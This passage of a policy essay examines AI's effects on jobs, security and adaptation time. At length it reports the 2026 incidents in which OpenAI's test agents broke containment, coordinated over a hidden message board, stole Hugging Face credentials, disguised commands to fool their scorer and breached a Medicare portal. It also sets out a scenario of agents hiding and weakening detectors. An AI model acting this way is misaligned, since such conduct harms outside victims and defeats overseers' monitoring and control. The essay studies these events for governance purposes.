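He and Kapoor have since tested part of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

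Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written what they were grading. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that they are known for one side of this debate, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. The result supports their view that judgement is still a bottleneck, but it doesn't show how long it will remain one, or whether developers need agents with good judgement to speed up research greatly.

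Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote a much longer response to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, they mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Much of the safety community sees an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

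The incidents offer some support to each community. Better isolation and monitoring are familiar security measures and might have stopped the agents, whatever their goals were. But one of the world's best-funded AI developers failed to contain them, so anyone who proposes relying on ordinary deployers to control their agents has to explain how a school district, for example, would do better.

### An AI system that finds software flaws

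AI could be extremely good at finding flaws in software without having a researcher's judgement, because a test shows whether an attack works. Attackers can use this ability to break into systems, and defenders can use it to repair the flaws first.

Defenders have coped with powerful tools before. For years, anyone has been able to download a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers already find flaws on a scale no person can match, and Google has added language models to its own. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders had the same tools and better access to the systems being tested.

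Security failures were disruptive in the internet's early years. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. It argues that the accident let institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan add that fifteen-year-olds could later bring down major shopping sites, and that government help might have reduced the damage. Fuzzers are also an imperfect comparison for AI agents, because they only find weaknesses and a person has to carry out the attack, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by themselves.

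A government faced with a new flaw-finding model could restrict access to it or pay for defence and repair:

| Stage | Restrict access | Fund defence and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Fewer attackers have the model, but so do fewer defenders | Experts use AI to test schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses |
| Reporting them | Approved users report what they find | Bug bounties reward anyone who reports a flaw, including in software from outside the technology industry |
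| Repairing the software | Maintainers get more time | Maintainers get money and tools |
| Installing the repair | Slow organisations get more time | Slow organisations get staff and support |
| Once attackers have a similar model | Most of the protection ends | Systems that people have repaired stay safer |

The staged releases of 2026 combined the two. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* recounts that Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. TechTarget objects that the evidence of danger came from Anthropic's own controlled experiments, and that outsiders had not seen the model in ordinary use. That justifies independent testing, but not a public release to gather evidence, since the first real-world evidence might be a successful attack.

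Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They consider Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, because they leave out so many poorly defended organisations. How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. If attackers will have a comparable model in four months and a hospital takes a year to update its systems, the delay will do little for that hospital unless someone pays to speed up the updates.

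Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reports that the Trump administration made limits on cybersecurity capabilities a condition of releasing US models. Hugging Face couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, so it turned to Chinese models. The software developer Simon Willison considers the incident the best case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort to protect open models from regulation.

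The limits on public models couldn't have stopped agents running inside OpenAI, and those limits hindered the response. We can't tell from one case how many other attacks the limits prevented. But Hugging Face's use of Chinese models suggests that useful alternatives were already available to anyone, including attackers. A better staged release would include approving hospitals, software maintainers and likely targets before an attack, giving them emergency access to the full model, and paying for repairs while the restriction lasted.

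## Jobs and income as a governance priority

If AI changes society mainly through ordinary work, most people will first notice the change in their jobs. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett forecast waves of job losses. These would come before most of the new wealth that could compensate for them, so a government would have to support displaced workers while the economy was still growing at about its usual rate. In this scenario, labour policy becomes a central part of AI governance.

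Erdil and Barnett think AI will probably take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades. During that time, AI would be better than people at some of the tasks in a job and worse at others. Some workers would become more productive, while others would have little of their job left. Talk of AI "taking jobs" doesn't distinguish between these groups, but a labour ministry would have to treat them differently.

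### Tasks, jobs, hiring and income

When a law firm uses AI to draft a paralegal's letters, it automates a task. The paralegal may spend the time on other work, and the firm may even need more paralegals if cheaper letters attract more clients. A job is lost only if the firm dismisses someone. The firm could also keep all its staff but stop hiring graduates, which would harm the graduates it would otherwise have hired.

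Labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, can fall even if everyone keeps their job. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If output doubles to 200 and workers receive 75, their pay rises by a quarter, but their share falls from 60% to 37.5%.

Task automation is already common. About 55% of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of those who had used it at work in the previous week, 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours.

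In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three times as many said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and workers may not know why an employer dismissed them.

Such a survey also misses jobs that employers decided not to offer. A separate survey of small businesses, PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, found that firms were about four times as likely to forgo hiring someone because of AI as to lay someone off. If other employers follow the same pattern, layoff figures will miss most of the early effect on jobs.

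### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they have recently used AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the question originally covered only AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 the bureau broadened it to any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Much of that jump probably came from the new wording, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast adoption grew.

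The broader question gives a more useful trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Much of the increase came after May, since the U.S. Census Bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), put the figure between 17% and 20% from December to May.

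In September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Census Bureau changed its wording again in the October questionnaire to use the new name, with a note that it used to be called AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering yes barely moved in the next round, to 24.2%, but the share who did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The data can't show whether the new name caused this 4.3-point rise, but it was more than half as large as the growth in adoption over the previous 11 months. That makes the series harder to use just as adoption seems to be picking up.

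Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In a Goldman Sachs survey of alumni of its small-business programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

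Adoption figures are a poor measure of displacement because a firm that uses a chatbot for marketing copy once a fortnight and a firm that has handed its customer service to AI both count as users.

### The employment gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with.

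Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

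The gap came from weaker hiring. Fewer young workers were leaving exposed jobs than before, whereas mass layoffs would have raised the number leaving. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

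The study is good evidence that something has gone wrong for these workers, but much weaker evidence that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose education was disrupted by the pandemic. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs cuts the gap to 9 points, and to 6 in a second sample, where chance alone could explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the data can't show which is right.

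The sample may also exaggerate the gap because it overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a large national survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then shrank, but by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' count, that reversal accounts for only 13 of the 30 points that young workers in the most exposed jobs have lost since mid-2020. The other 17 took them below their 2018–2019 position. The early start therefore doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the later decline.

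### Remote work as a rival explanation

Deming suspects remote work, and *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the most detailed case for it. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home, so a firm with many remote staff has a reason to hire experienced people. The jobs most exposed to AI are also largely those that people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

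Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

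Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat this test with payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring after they accounted for remote work. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified junior workers differently. The management scholar Peter Cappelli, who thinks remote work does harm beginners, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's paper had only "very indirect" measures of it. This criticism applies less to one of their tests, in which they used firms' actual offers of remote or hybrid work and found a similar result. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out large effects of AI. Their results concern the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, before the most capable agents were available.

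### Graduates in 2026 and evidence from other countries

Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, when one would be likely if AI were shutting them out of work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* uses the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate and covers people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their unemployment is usually almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

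This doesn't contradict the Stanford study. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, while the payroll data would show one fewer young programmer. The household survey is also small enough to miss a modest change. It is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but it can't show whether graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

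Results from other countries are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports on a new indicator that Germany's ifo Institute published on 9 November. It showed that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in the most exposed occupations grew slightly. But Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and found no confirmation that AI was disproportionately harming young people. It covered a wider age group, 15 to 29, and sorted occupations by actual AI use. The share of newly hired young people going into high-use occupations rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

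Canada's data fit the AI explanation even less well. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% between 2022 and 2026 in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most vulnerable to replacement.

AI may well be reducing the hiring of beginners in some occupations, particularly where it can do a whole task by itself, but nobody has reliably measured how much. Most studies of this effect rank jobs by what AI could do in them, so anything else that affected the same jobs after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because a firm that is already growing or struggling may be more likely to adopt it.

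### Matching policy to the speed of change

The remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is the main problem, employers can bring beginners and their managers into the office together more often. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* describes this as much more manageable than widespread displacement by AI, and calls for detailed data on AI adoption at work to separate the two causes.

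Better data on AI and jobs would be cheap to collect. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three short questions to the monthly household survey, including whether people use generative AI for work and how often. The survey covers roughly 60,000 households, and the answers would link AI use directly to employment. The Stanford group also plans to update its main results every month, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

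Wages would be another signal of whether AI is moving into harder tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests comparing the pay of copywriters, whose work is relatively easy to automate, with that of nurses, teachers and tradespeople. If only the copywriters' pay falls, AI is probably still confined to easier tasks. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is probably moving into harder ones. In May 2026 the gaps were not shrinking.

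Beyond monitoring, the main policies suit different kinds of change:

| Policy | How it works | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teaches skills for jobs that employers still need to fill | Slow change | AI may take over the new job too |
| Unemployment insurance | Replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time | Fast change, with other jobs available later | Usually requires a work record |
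| Wage insurance | Covers part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | Fast change that lowers pay more than employment | Does nothing for people who can't find work |
| Automatic stabilisers | Raise benefits and reduce taxes as incomes fall, without a new law | Sudden, widespread losses | Spending rises as tax revenue falls |
| Capital taxes | Collect more from profits and other income from ownership | A lasting fall in labour's share | Companies may invest less or move profits abroad |
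| Public funds and shared ownership | Give citizens a share of company profits | A lasting fall in labour's share | A fund takes years to grow |

Unemployment and wage insurance would do little for the people the Stanford study is about, because someone who has never had a job has no lost wage to insure. A subsidy for employers who take on trainees would help them more directly, and it would be useful whether AI or remote work caused the fall in junior hiring. Employers would claim it for some people they would have hired anyway, so a government should probably start with the occupations where junior hiring has fallen most.

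Retraining is useful only if the new occupation lasts reasonably long. If AI spreads over decades, a bookkeeper can spend two years learning another trade and still have time to use it. If AI takes over a new set of tasks every year, income support is safer because it doesn't require officials to guess which occupations will last. Brookings describes research by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are most exposed and which could adapt to job losses. A government could use this research to decide where to offer retraining and where to offer income support.

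If AI lets companies produce more with fewer workers, profits could grow while income from wages, which most households depend on, stagnates. A capital tax can redirect some of those profits each year. A public fund holds shares and pays citizens from the returns, much as Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A government can raise a tax after profits appear, but it has to buy shares before their price rises to get the full benefit.

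The studies of young workers can't show whether such measures are needed yet, because they measure employment, hiring and pay rather than labour's share of income. AI Frontiers warns that governments that borrow against an AI boom that never comes could face debt crises and inflation, while those that prepare only for modest growth could face mass displacement with only today's unemployment systems in place. Given these risks, governments have reason to avoid promising large permanent payments now, but they can still design them.

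### Calm labour markets before an abrupt change

On the research-centric account, labour statistics could look reassuring until shortly before a very large change. Research could accelerate inside AI developers, whose staff are a tiny part of the workforce, while banks, hospitals and shops kept using older models. The developers could then release systems that can do many different jobs at about the same time.

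Some signs would appear first inside the companies developing AI. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究：AI 最先冲击年轻劳动者，尤其是软件、客服岗位* reports that junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires to 9% after the start of 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that it is an unusual company, and it hires far too few people to affect national figures.

Employment can also stay high while AI takes over most of a job. An employer still needs customer-service workers if AI can't handle a few of the calls, and AI may make those workers more productive. Once AI can handle those calls too, the employer may not need anyone in the role. Steady progress in AI could therefore leave employment almost unchanged for a long time and then cause it to fall steeply. If automated research produced systems without the weaknesses that had kept workers necessary, many occupations could reach that point at the same time.

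Governments that waited for clear evidence in the unemployment figures would probably act too late in this case. The Stanford group first documented the gap among young workers in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about its cause. By Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress could become ten times as fast in about half that time. Once the evidence was in, a legislature would have to pass a law and an agency would have to build a way to pay people. Labour statistics also measure only the effects of systems that employers already use, not those of a better model that a developer hasn't released.

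The best reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI would still take years to spread through the economy, however fast it improved. Current adoption supports this. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the share of firms using AI will rise from 20.3% in 2025 to only about 45% by 2030. Few of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had built AI into their core work. Physical tasks such as wiring a house or lifting a patient would also require suitable robots, even if the AI were perfect.

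That reply is persuasive for much of the economy but less so for work that people do entirely on computers. Many of today's systems are tools that someone has to learn and supervise. A company would need to reorganise much less to use a system that could take instructions by email, work with the company's existing software and ask questions when stuck. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that such a system could also help with its own installation and legal paperwork. New companies could build their business around it and take customers from slower rivals.

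Counting the firms that use AI also understates how many workers adoption could affect, because most firms are small, while large firms employ many people and adopt AI sooner. The OECD expects more than 80% of large firms to use AI by 2030. Hiring could fall even before firms adopt AI, since an employer that expects a capable system next year has little reason to train a graduate this year.

Slow diffusion would probably prevent all employment from collapsing at once, but it might not protect office workers for long. A government could prepare by building a system that can pay many people quickly, including those with no work record, and by deciding in advance what loss of income would trigger the payments. This system would cost relatively little to maintain if employment stayed high.

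Paying for it would be harder, because many countries fund unemployment benefits largely through taxes on wages. This works when most people keep their jobs and the unemployed soon return to work. If AI permanently replaced a large part of the workforce, revenue from wage taxes would shrink while claims grew. The government would need another source of money, probably the profits of the companies using or selling AI. A country whose employers bought their AI from foreign developers might be unable to tax many of those profits.

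## Early warnings and the time society has to adapt

A government that has prepared emergency payments or limits on automated research still has to know when to use them. It may be counting on a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but reveals a larger danger in time to act.

An incident is useful as an early warning only if someone notices it, people attribute it to the right cause, and those in charge believe the explanation and act while action still helps. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers. If the staff blame an old server, they will replace it and leave the real weakness unfixed. If they identify the agent but the health ministry treats the attack as a freak accident, other hospitals will stay exposed. And if the ministry understands the danger but takes a year to respond to a tool that criminals will have in a month, it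 will act too late to prevent the harm.

### Public disruption or secret progress

In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI's takeoff, when it begins to transform the world, will be "diffuse and salient". They expect automation to change a large share of the economy and cause waves of job losses that would be highly visible to most people.

People would notice job losses, but they could easily misread them. Economists already disagree about whether AI is behind the fall in junior hiring. Job losses are also mainly evidence of AI's effects on employment. A legislature might respond to layoffs at call centres by funding unemployment insurance, but the layoffs would provide little evidence about whether an unreleased model could escape its developer's control.

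Participants in CSET's workshop considered the opposite case, in which AI research accelerates in secret. Toner and colleagues write that even the developer's own staff might then miss the signs. As AI did more of the research, its work would probably become harder for people to understand, and competition would leave them less time to check it. The participants disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and that preparation should start now.

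If a developer kept an acceleration in its AI research secret, the public might get no warning before the first serious harm. But the secret could come out by accident if the developer's agents attacked someone outside the company, because the victim would have its own evidence and reasons to speak up.

### How long the buffer lasts

Adaptation time is the time between the first usable sign of a capability and its wide availability or harmful use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. Society can therefore adapt without stopping the spread, though slowing it allows more time.

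Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between an ability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet. The buffer is temporary because any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, even as frontier models get more expensive. Something that requires a world-class computing cluster today may run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later.

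Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models so that the buffer ends later. Better forecasts can make it start earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices create known pathogens.

In an intelligence explosion, the length of the buffer would depend on why open models are behind. Suppose they reach a given capability four months after the best closed model, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months at most, and AI progress then becomes ten times as fast.

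If open developers are behind by a fixed amount of progress and research speeds up tenfold for everyone, including them, the buffer shrinks from 120 days to 12. If they are behind because they need four months to obtain chips and train a model, faster research leaves the buffer at four months. A mixture seems more likely. If training takes three months and catching up on research takes one, only the research month shrinks, to three days, so the buffer would be about 93 days.

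Even if the buffer stayed the same length, it would be harder to use. At ten times today's speed, the frontier would advance as far in four months as it now does in more than three years, so other dangerous capabilities would appear while defenders were still dealing with the first. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

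The result is different if one developer speeds up and open developers don't. After a month at ten times the speed, that developer would have made ten months of progress. Open developers, who started four months behind, would reach the same point 14 months after the speed-up began, so the buffer would last 13 months. The buffer would help defenders if they knew what was coming, but they couldn't use it if the developer kept its progress secret. It could also end overnight if someone stole a copy of the model.

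Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. In that case the buffer may not exist, because an agent can do harm on the day its developer first runs it internally, before anyone else has a similar model.

### Which defences AI can speed up

AI can help most with defences that are mainly computer work. It can search a program for flaws, write a fix, and run thousands of tests in a day. Once the fix works, a software company can send it to every customer at almost no cost.

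A vaccine is different because, even if AI designs a candidate quickly, researchers still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and watch for side effects, and a factory then has to make the doses. Suppose a medical defence takes six months to design and twelve months to test and produce. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total falls only from 18 months to about 12.6. Attackers might gain a new capability in days, while the defence would still take over a year.

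Toner's examples for biosecurity include stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and factories that can quickly expand vaccine production. Most of these must be in place before an attack to help much. Governments therefore have reason to start on them at the first credible forecast, and to save quick responses such as software repairs for threats they can't yet describe.

Digital defences also depend on people and institutions. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security risk. They didn't release a new version at the time, so the repair didn't reach the people who needed it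 for months, and AI that wrote it faster would not have helped them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of these ideas so far began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was measuring how well its models could break into software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the agents on isolated virtual computers with some safeguards switched off, so that the results would reflect their full abilities. Most of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

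Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents working on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files and divide up the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, some after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

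They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. It still gave them administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and copies of four private code repositories.

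Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, gave the public warning. It caught and contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

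By then, the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network. This triggered an alert on 19 July, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials as stolen, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The admission would probably have taken longer without evidence from both companies.

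OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

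The people leading that response didn't know how important the message board was. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the May observations and the break-in. People saw the warnings and sometimes identified the cause, but the company didn't treat them as evidence of a larger danger.

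### What kind of warning was it?

Attributing the attack on Hugging Face took more than identifying whose agents carried it out. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, had assumed that the agents were trying to steal answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) also describes underestimating how many agents took part and how readily they helped one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A regulator who relied on the first public accounts could have drawn the wrong lessons.

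Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. METR acknowledges that it knew while editing that the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI was forthcoming, but this kind of arrangement is still a fragile way to learn about the next incident.

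A full investigation would also ask whether a particular stage of training had caused the behaviour and whether the proposed remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. With a 12-day buffer, governments would have to act on the first inquiry's findings.

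OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Cotra agrees but thinks the next one may be less clear. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents disguised commands to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. More capable agents might hide from people too and keep running secretly inside the company. In her scenario, they then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gain influence as the developer hands over more of its work. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step, a lasting secret operation, within about six months of the incident.

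OpenAI puts more weight on the test's unusual conditions, which combined impossible tasks, very persistent agents and reduced safeguards. When the company later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

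These results are good evidence that ordinary safeguards help, but they come from the company that failed to use them where it needed them. Cotra's forecast is a personal judgement about abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The agents' clumsy attempts at concealment don't show that they would try to seize control of a company, but those attempts make it unwise to assume that the next agents will leave such a clear record.

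### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its records for other cases, and it found one from three weeks earlier. During an internal test, an agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

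Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents released by the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, with an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. The two disclosures went very differently:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
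|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Victim learned of it | By 16 July, from its own investigation | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

The Australian government therefore received no notice for 83 days, and for at least 29 of those OpenAI knew what its agent had done. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even if it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents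 by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI may have acted faster in July because the attack was larger and still unfolding. But Hugging Face had also gone public, so OpenAI couldn't choose when the story came out. It could in the Medicare case, because the victim had noticed nothing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. If those systems had caught it in June, OpenAI might have learned what its agents could do before they reached Hugging Face.

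The government also took time to respond to the email. Staff found it about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. By then more than five and a half days had passed, almost half of the 12-day buffer in the earlier calculation. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The agency had only one old website to deal with, and OpenAI had told it what the weakness was. A government that had to search thousands of systems for an unknown flaw would need much longer.

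### What changed afterwards

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

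OpenAI also paused because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, so it is hard to know how much it would have paused because of the break-in alone. It did change the rule that had failed in June. If monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, a considerable expense for a company racing its competitors.

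In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. This time it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. AI sped up this defensive work, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

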